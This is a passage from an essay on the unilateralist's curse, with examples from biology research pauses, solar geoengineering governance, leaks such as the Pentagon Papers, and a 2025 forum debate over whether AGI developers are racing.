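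A vote can meet this standard. In the five-agent model, a member judging alone whether an initiative is worth +1 or −1 is right 84% of the time, compared with 97% for one who follows the majority. The parallel is weaker for the tallest-decides rule, because the tallest person's judgment is no more reliable than anyone else's. On Raz's argument, a member who knows far more than the rest of the group also has less reason to defer to them.

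### Voluntary restraint in biology

Researchers have sometimes deferred in this way without any law requiring it. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could jointly settle their safety concerns. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced broad agreement on guidelines for the research.

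The voting norm has no rule for what to do while the group is deciding, and the pause provided one. The scientists then decided by consensus instead of by voting. The risk of consensus is that any one member can spoil the initiative, as with a Security Council veto. Discussion beforehand makes this less likely, and the microbiologists had months for it.

Douglas describes a later pause, in January 2012, when influenza researchers agreed to stop a disputed line of work for sixty days. The pause lasted a year, although any of them could have broken it. Douglas argues that a delay of months or years may be long enough to prepare regulations or defenses. He is answering scientists who sometimes say that holding back is futile because someone else will soon make the same discovery.

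In the early 2000s, after two studies that some thought could help people make biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to watch for papers that were especially open to misuse and to seek outside advice on them. Bostrom and colleagues think this agreement may have helped to lift the curse even though it had no legal force. But it covers only the journals that take part. An author rejected by one journal can submit to another, so the most permissive journal decides whether the paper is published.

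Screening also comes late. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, a paper Sandberg co-wrote, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) recount that one of the researchers in the influenza dispute had already presented his work at a conference when an advisory board to the US government recommended against publication. They warn that arguing publicly over whether to suppress a result draws attention to it. Secrecy can also do harm. In another case, scientists withheld a key detail of a discovery as a precaution, which severely limited how many groups could work on a countermeasure. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original findings.

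### Cooling the planet

There is hardly any institution to defer to on solar geoengineering, which means cooling the earth by reflecting sunlight. Martin and Moore (2025), in *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance*, find that no treaty specifically governs it and that existing treaties would restrain a determined country only weakly. One treaty bans hostile changes to the environment but expressly exempts peaceful ones. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity recommended that governments allow no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until scientists had studied it enough. The recommendation is not binding, and the United States is not a party.

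Countries have since proposed two resolutions on the subject at the UN Environment Assembly and adopted neither, according to Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026). *Who decides?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, reports that there is still no agreement on who will decide whether to use the technology, who will control it, or on what terms.

Companies are going ahead anyway. Martin and Moore mention Make Sunsets, which began releasing particles in 2022, and Stardust. Luke Iseman of Make Sunsets rejects deference outright, saying in Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat* that "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it". Young (2026) reports in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* that Stardust wants governments as customers. Selling to governments would leave the decision with them, but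 it could also increase the number of governments able to act alone.

That number may be smaller than the twenty in the original example. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) consider a program to cool the earth by 1°C by mid-century, which would need perhaps several hundred specialized aircraft that don't yet exist. They conclude that about ten states could build such a fleet, and that only the United States and China could use it against strong opposition. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) likewise reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the climate.

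In the model, the chance that someone undertakes an initiative worth −1 falls from 96.8% with twenty agents to 29.2% with two. But Horton and colleagues chose an extreme case, and more countries might manage a smaller or slower program. Martin and Moore add that a small state might start a program it could not sustain. Stopping suddenly would make temperatures jump, so other countries might feel forced to take over.

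The voting norm gives odd results if only two states can act. A majority of two is both, so either state could block the project, and the rest of the world would have no say. Horton and colleagues recommend talks between the United States and China, but they also want the interests of other countries represented, especially those of the Global South, which in practice would widen the group beyond those able to act.

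No meeting like Asilomar has settled the matter for geoengineering. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports a private meeting of researchers, advocates and funders, but people in those roles can't make commitments for governments. The microbiologists of 1974 could keep their promise themselves, by not doing the experiments.

Governments may also have other aims. In the negotiations examined in two ARIA-funded studies of how decisions about cooling the planet might be made, politics, strategic competition and national sovereignty tended to outweigh concern for the climate, and negotiators often overlooked scientific experts. A government that wants a strategic advantage may refuse to obey a vote even if it agrees with everyone else about what the aerosols would do.

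## Does the principle lead to too much inaction?

Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who went ahead even though most people around them objected. A rule against acting alone would presumably have stopped some of them. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves and concede that it is "not at all clear" that universal adoption of the principle would historically have done more good than harm.

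Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, the American analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was. Other officials were cleared to read the papers and could have leaked them too, but presumably most thought a leak would do no good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among these officials, he would have had to keep the papers secret.

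In the 2013 draft, Bostrom and colleagues also discuss Galileo. The principle seems to imply that he should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped arguing that the earth goes round the sun. They call this "embarrassing for our argumentation", and they left Galileo out of the published paper.

The objection is most serious when a whole group makes the same mistake. Suppose an initiative is worth +2, but a prejudice shared by all five agents lowers each estimate by 3. If each agent acts whenever their own estimate is positive, someone goes ahead 57.8% of the time. If each acts only when their estimate exceeds 1, the figure falls to 10.9%, and a majority vote approves the initiative only 3.1% of the time. In this case the most optimistic agent is usually closest to the truth, and both remedies make it harder for that agent to act.

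In *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, Hornbein (2020) argues that people are already under heavy pressure to conform. They copy those around them and stay loyal to their friends, and dissenters risk anything from lost funding to execution. He thinks a general principle of conformity would slow progress further, and that people who want caution should point to specific harms instead. In fields such as weapons technology, he says, those harms are already widely understood, and altruists acting alone are a minor factor at most.

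Two of the paper's cases count against this. The staff of *The Progressive* knew that publishing the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb could help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build one. They published anyway because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War by keeping nuclear policy from public scrutiny. With the Australian rabbits, the harm wasn't understood in advance. Thomas Austin reportedly said a few of them "could do little harm".

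### Reading the historical record

Lone action may look better in hindsight than it was, because people remember the successes. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the successes may have been rarer than the failures but more extreme. That would explain why they stand out, but lone action could still have done more good than harm overall, as it would if nine failures each did 1 unit of harm and one success did 20 units of good. A fair test would need a list of lone initiatives chosen without regard to how they turned out, with an estimate of how much good or harm each did.

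Such estimates can be hard to make even for the people involved. Joseph Rotblat, whose disclosure started the British atomic bomb project, later left the Manhattan Project. He had come to think he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

Bostrom and colleagues also reply that Ellsberg could have imagined a wider vote that included people outside the government, many of whom might have favored the leak. But someone who wants to act can usually think of a group that would approve, so this reply works only if the agent decides whose votes count before guessing the result. It also does little to justify Galileo's actions if most people of his time would have voted against him.

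Another reply in the draft, which Bostrom and colleagues dropped from the 2016 paper, is that humanity may have been lucky. A gambler who is irrationally sure of a dice roll can still win. Such luck would be expected to run out over centuries, but according to the draft, the bets may have been correlated, with many people in effect sharing one large bet that science and innovation would turn out well. That bet could have been unwise given the information available and still have succeeded.

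This is possible, but a defender of almost any rule could explain away a bad record in the same way. A bet that pays off is also some evidence that the odds were better than they seemed.

### Existing pressure against acting alone

A better reply, from Bostrom and colleagues, is that the curse may have offset an opposing bias. If scholars in past centuries deferred far too much to authority, having many people able to act would have moved the amount of unilateral action closer to the right level. The curse could then have benefited humanity while still being a source of error.

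Suppose fear of punishment keeps people from undertaking any initiative they estimate to be worth less than 2. If only one person can act, an initiative worth +1 goes ahead just 15.9% of the time. If five people can act, it goes ahead 57.8% of the time, and one worth −1 still goes ahead less than 1% of the time. The table gives results for five agents with different thresholds, when initiatives worth +1 and −1 are equally common.

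| Each acts on an estimate above | Goes ahead, *V\** = −1 | Goes ahead, *V\** = +1 | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 99.99% | 0.21 |
| 1 | 10.9% | 96.9% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 57.8% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.02% | 10.9% | 0.05 |

Naive agents gain by raising their threshold from 0 to 1. But if fear has already raised it to 1, they are close to the best level without having thought about the curse, and raising it by another 1 makes them worse off. The draft compares this to putting a nice new boot on the left foot while keeping an old moccasin on the right. It suggests trying to remove both biases together, but warns that if this isn't possible, introducing the principle could make things worse overall. The published paper drops the comparison and says only that the principle would worsen any existing bias against acting alone.

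The two explanations of history therefore lead to different advice. If lone action paid off through luck, people should adopt the principle now. If it offset too much deference, they should first find out whether that deference persists. Bostrom and colleagues think it may have largely disappeared in science, since scientists now win prizes for originality and for being first.

Hornbein's list of pressures suggests otherwise, but it shouldn't include the difficulty of working out better ways of doing things, which he considers the most important obstacle. That difficulty slows progress, but it also makes people's estimates less reliable, and larger errors make the unilateralist's curse worse.

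In experiments by Lewis and colleagues, participants disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome but still usually acted too often, which is some evidence that ordinary reluctance isn't enough to prevent this. But none of the participants faced prosecution, as Ellsberg did. Better evidence would come from an anonymous survey asking people in a particular field how often they had held back from something they thought would do good, and why. If most said they feared punishment, the principle would add little in that field.

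### Shared aims and powerful groups

The principle applies only to agents who are trying to promote the common good. In a note to the draft, Bostrom and colleagues say that Galileo's case may not qualify, because it is unclear that many others could have done what he did or that everyone involved cared only about the common good. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that the Church had a different view of what was good, and that many of those who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers had been involved in what the papers revealed.

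For this reason, the principle doesn't apply to some of Hornbein's examples, such as Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. Neither was overruling well-meaning colleagues with a different estimate. Ignaz Semmelweis, who pressed doctors to wash their hands before delivering babies, is a better example for Hornbein, since the doctors who resisted him presumably wanted their patients to live.

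Motives also affect how much an agent can learn from other people's inaction. Their inaction is evidence that an act would do harm only if they would have acted had they thought it would do good. Officials who feared prison or wanted to protect themselves would have kept the Pentagon Papers secret whatever they thought of a leak, so Ellsberg could infer little from their silence. A secret ballot would help to show why they stayed silent. If most officials voted for release but none had leaked the papers, they had not stayed silent because they thought a leak would do harm.

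The draft also has a section, absent from the published paper, on the danger of strengthening groups that are already powerful. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses that any one of them could destroy by withdrawing. Society may be better off if each boss withdraws as soon as it suits him. But if the bosses sincerely believe they serve the common good, they may try to follow the principle and become slower to withdraw, which would help keep the cartel going. The same section discusses Ellsberg, because the people most likely to welcome the leak, such as the public and opponents of the war, had no access to the papers.

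### The cost of caution

A higher threshold mainly makes a group miss initiatives of modest value. If four agents raise their threshold from 0 to 1, the chance that nobody undertakes an initiative worth +0.5 rises from 1% to 23%, but the chance that someone undertakes one worth −0.5 falls from 77% to 24%. Even at the higher threshold, they miss an initiative worth +2 less than 0.1% of the time. A group risks missing large benefits mainly when the whole group is biased against them, as in the example of the common prejudice.

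Combining remedies can lose much more value. Suppose five agents adopt a threshold of 1 and then hold a majority vote, in which each votes yes only if their estimate is above 1. An initiative worth +1 passes 50% of the time, compared with 97% if they vote yes on any estimate above 0. The average result falls from 0.47 to 0.25, barely better than the 0.21 for naive agents.

The agents have corrected for the curse twice, once by reasoning and once by voting. When anyone can act alone, an agent is decisive only if all the others have declined, which is evidence against the initiative. In a majority vote of five, an agent's ballot is decisive only if the other four split two against two, which is no evidence either way. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* suggests that correcting for the curse by reasoning may be more realistic than Bostrom and colleagues suppose. If so, a group that introduces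 a vote should tell its members to stop correcting for the curse in their own reasoning.

People may also replace the principle with a simpler rule against ever acting alone. In 2019 the forum LessWrong held an exercise in honor of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm. LessWrong gave some users codes that would take down its front page for a day, and asked them not to use the codes. When one user proposed a trade involving the codes and a $1,672 donation to charity, others objected strongly.

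One participant complained that people were refusing any lone action that someone might disagree with. He thought this was fine when little was at stake, but that in important cases a group should work out whether the action still looked good after allowing for the curse. He proposed that each person first form their own view and then go along with the majority, which is much closer to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend. Another participant replied that the exercise was meant to build trust and practice cooperating, by not pressing the button even when pressing it seemed like a good idea, which is a separate reason for restraint. Petrov himself had acted alone, and Hornbein counts him among the people whose lone action did good.

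### Where later safeguards catch mistakes

Armstrong accepts the paper's argument and asks where it matters in practice. He thinks it very unlikely that a single city would begin cooling the planet over the world's objections, because countries have experience handling problems such as pollution. They negotiate at length until every powerful party at least grudgingly accepts the result. Countries designed these negotiations to solve coordination problems, but the parties also share information and estimates, which counters the curse.

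He compares this with an argument, named after the eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke, that a society's institutions contain collective wisdom about how to restrain dangerous tendencies. Even without accepting this, he says, we can see that institutions adapt to past problems, so individuals don't have to reason perfectly. Some institutions even use people's mistakes. A market economy needs entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people consider worthless, even though most of those ideas do turn out to be worthless. An entrepreneur who thinks about the curse may rightly expect to fail, but society benefits because many people try.

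The five-agent model supports him if the safeguards are good. Suppose the agents are naive, but a later review stops nine in ten harmful initiatives and lets every good one through. The average result is 0.47, about as good as a majority vote. If the agents also adopt a threshold of 1, the average rises only to 0.48.

Armstrong names three cases where society has no such protection. One is tail risks, which are small chances of extreme harm. His example is research that altered flu viruses, which could have escaped from a laboratory or helped someone make a weapon. When challenged, the researchers relied on internal reviews, reviewers with similar priorities and general arguments for pursuing knowledge. Those methods had developed for ordinary research, and he sees no reason to expect them to work for rare disasters. There is little data on such disasters, so people have to rely on models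 and reach very different estimates, which makes the curse worse.

Under-regulated areas are another exception. In the 1920s, governments had no effective way to detect and control pollution, so nothing stopped the makers of leaded gasoline from selling a product that turned out to be disastrous. Armstrong argues that its designer should have taken much more care. Where regulators exist but are corrupt, badly managed or influenced by the industry, companies must take on that responsibility themselves.

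The last exception is new technologies, which governments seldom regulate in advance. Armstrong worries most about large technology companies, because they can release a product to huge numbers of people at once. If the product is popular but harms a large group, for example by automating an entire profession, governments may find it hard to regulate afterwards. A small company has less reason to worry about the curse, because regulators can more easily step in later. In 2016, Armstrong said that future artificial intelligence, unlike the systems of the time, would belong to all three categories.

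One could judge whether a field has adequate safeguards by looking at how often later checks have caught harmful projects there, and how much damage those projects did before they were caught. This is easier for drugs, which go through many trials, than for kinds of disaster that have never happened.

Even without a treaty, there may be stronger safeguards against unilateral geoengineering than the paper's opening example suggests. A program large enough to change the climate would be hard to hide and vulnerable to military attack, so a country would need the strength to defend it for years. Opponents could also release warming gases or soot to cancel out the cooling. India, for instance, would probably not start a program that dramatically changed China's weather unless China agreed, because doing so would risk war.

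If other countries can stop or reverse the cooling, no country can settle the outcome alone. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that a milder form of the curse remains when people can undo an initiative. They may waste resources undoing it, the damage may come before anyone notices, and the two sides may use up resources counteracting each other. How well opposition protects against this depends on how small a program could be and still noticeably affect the climate, and how quickly other countries could detect it and respond.

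### The dispute over building AGI

People on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed in May 2025 about whether AGI developers share an aim. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, argued that developers face a coordination problem in which they might all privately agree that racing ahead without robust safety guarantees is madness, but none wants to hold back while the others continue.

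Matthew Barnett disagreed in a comment the next day, drawing on a model by the economist Chad Jones. He argued that an AI catastrophe would kill the developers along with everyone else, so they can't push the risk onto outsiders the way a factory does when it pours waste into a river. He also argued that higher incomes and medical advances would benefit people far beyond the company that first developed the AI. In his view, companies seem to be racing because they disagree about how large the risks and benefits are.

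Barnett meant this as a reason to doubt that developers are in a trap. But if they have the same stake in the outcome and disagree only about the value of going ahead, they resemble the agents in Bostrom and colleagues' model. The developer with the lowest estimate of the risk could then set the pace for everyone.

Another participant replied that disagreement about the risk makes matters worse, but that rivalry is also important. A company that falls behind may go bankrupt, and a state that falls behind may fear its rival's power. Each therefore accepts slightly more risk than it otherwise would, and the total risk grows.

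Barnett answered that the curse is mainly a worry when an initiative is harmful, that it usually helps good projects to proceed, and that regulators with a veto can cause the opposite problem by blocking progress. These points are consistent with the model. But nobody knows for certain beforehand whether an initiative is good, which is why, under the principle, agents should set their level of restraint in advance.

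Barnett also proposed testing whether AI companies wanted everyone to slow down but felt forced to compete. If so, he argued, they would be lobbying for international rules that would slow them all, and at the time he knew of no such lobbying. The other participant believed most company leaders who expected to build AGI would want a year or two for safety work if competition allowed it. Lobbying records would help settle the disagreement, although a company might stay silent for other reasons, such as fear that the rules would restrict it more than its rivals.

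If rivalry is the main cause, asking each developer to correct its estimate won't be enough, and restraint by only one side could add to the danger. In the comments on Sharpe's post, Carl Shulman argued that if the United States slowed down without an agreement that could hold, its lead over China would shrink, leaving less time for safety work when it mattered most. He favored an international agreement instead. Another commenter, Larks, replied that China might slow down too, either because it felt less pressure to hurry or because it had been copying American models. Shulman granted that the point about copying had some truth but still expected the gap to close.
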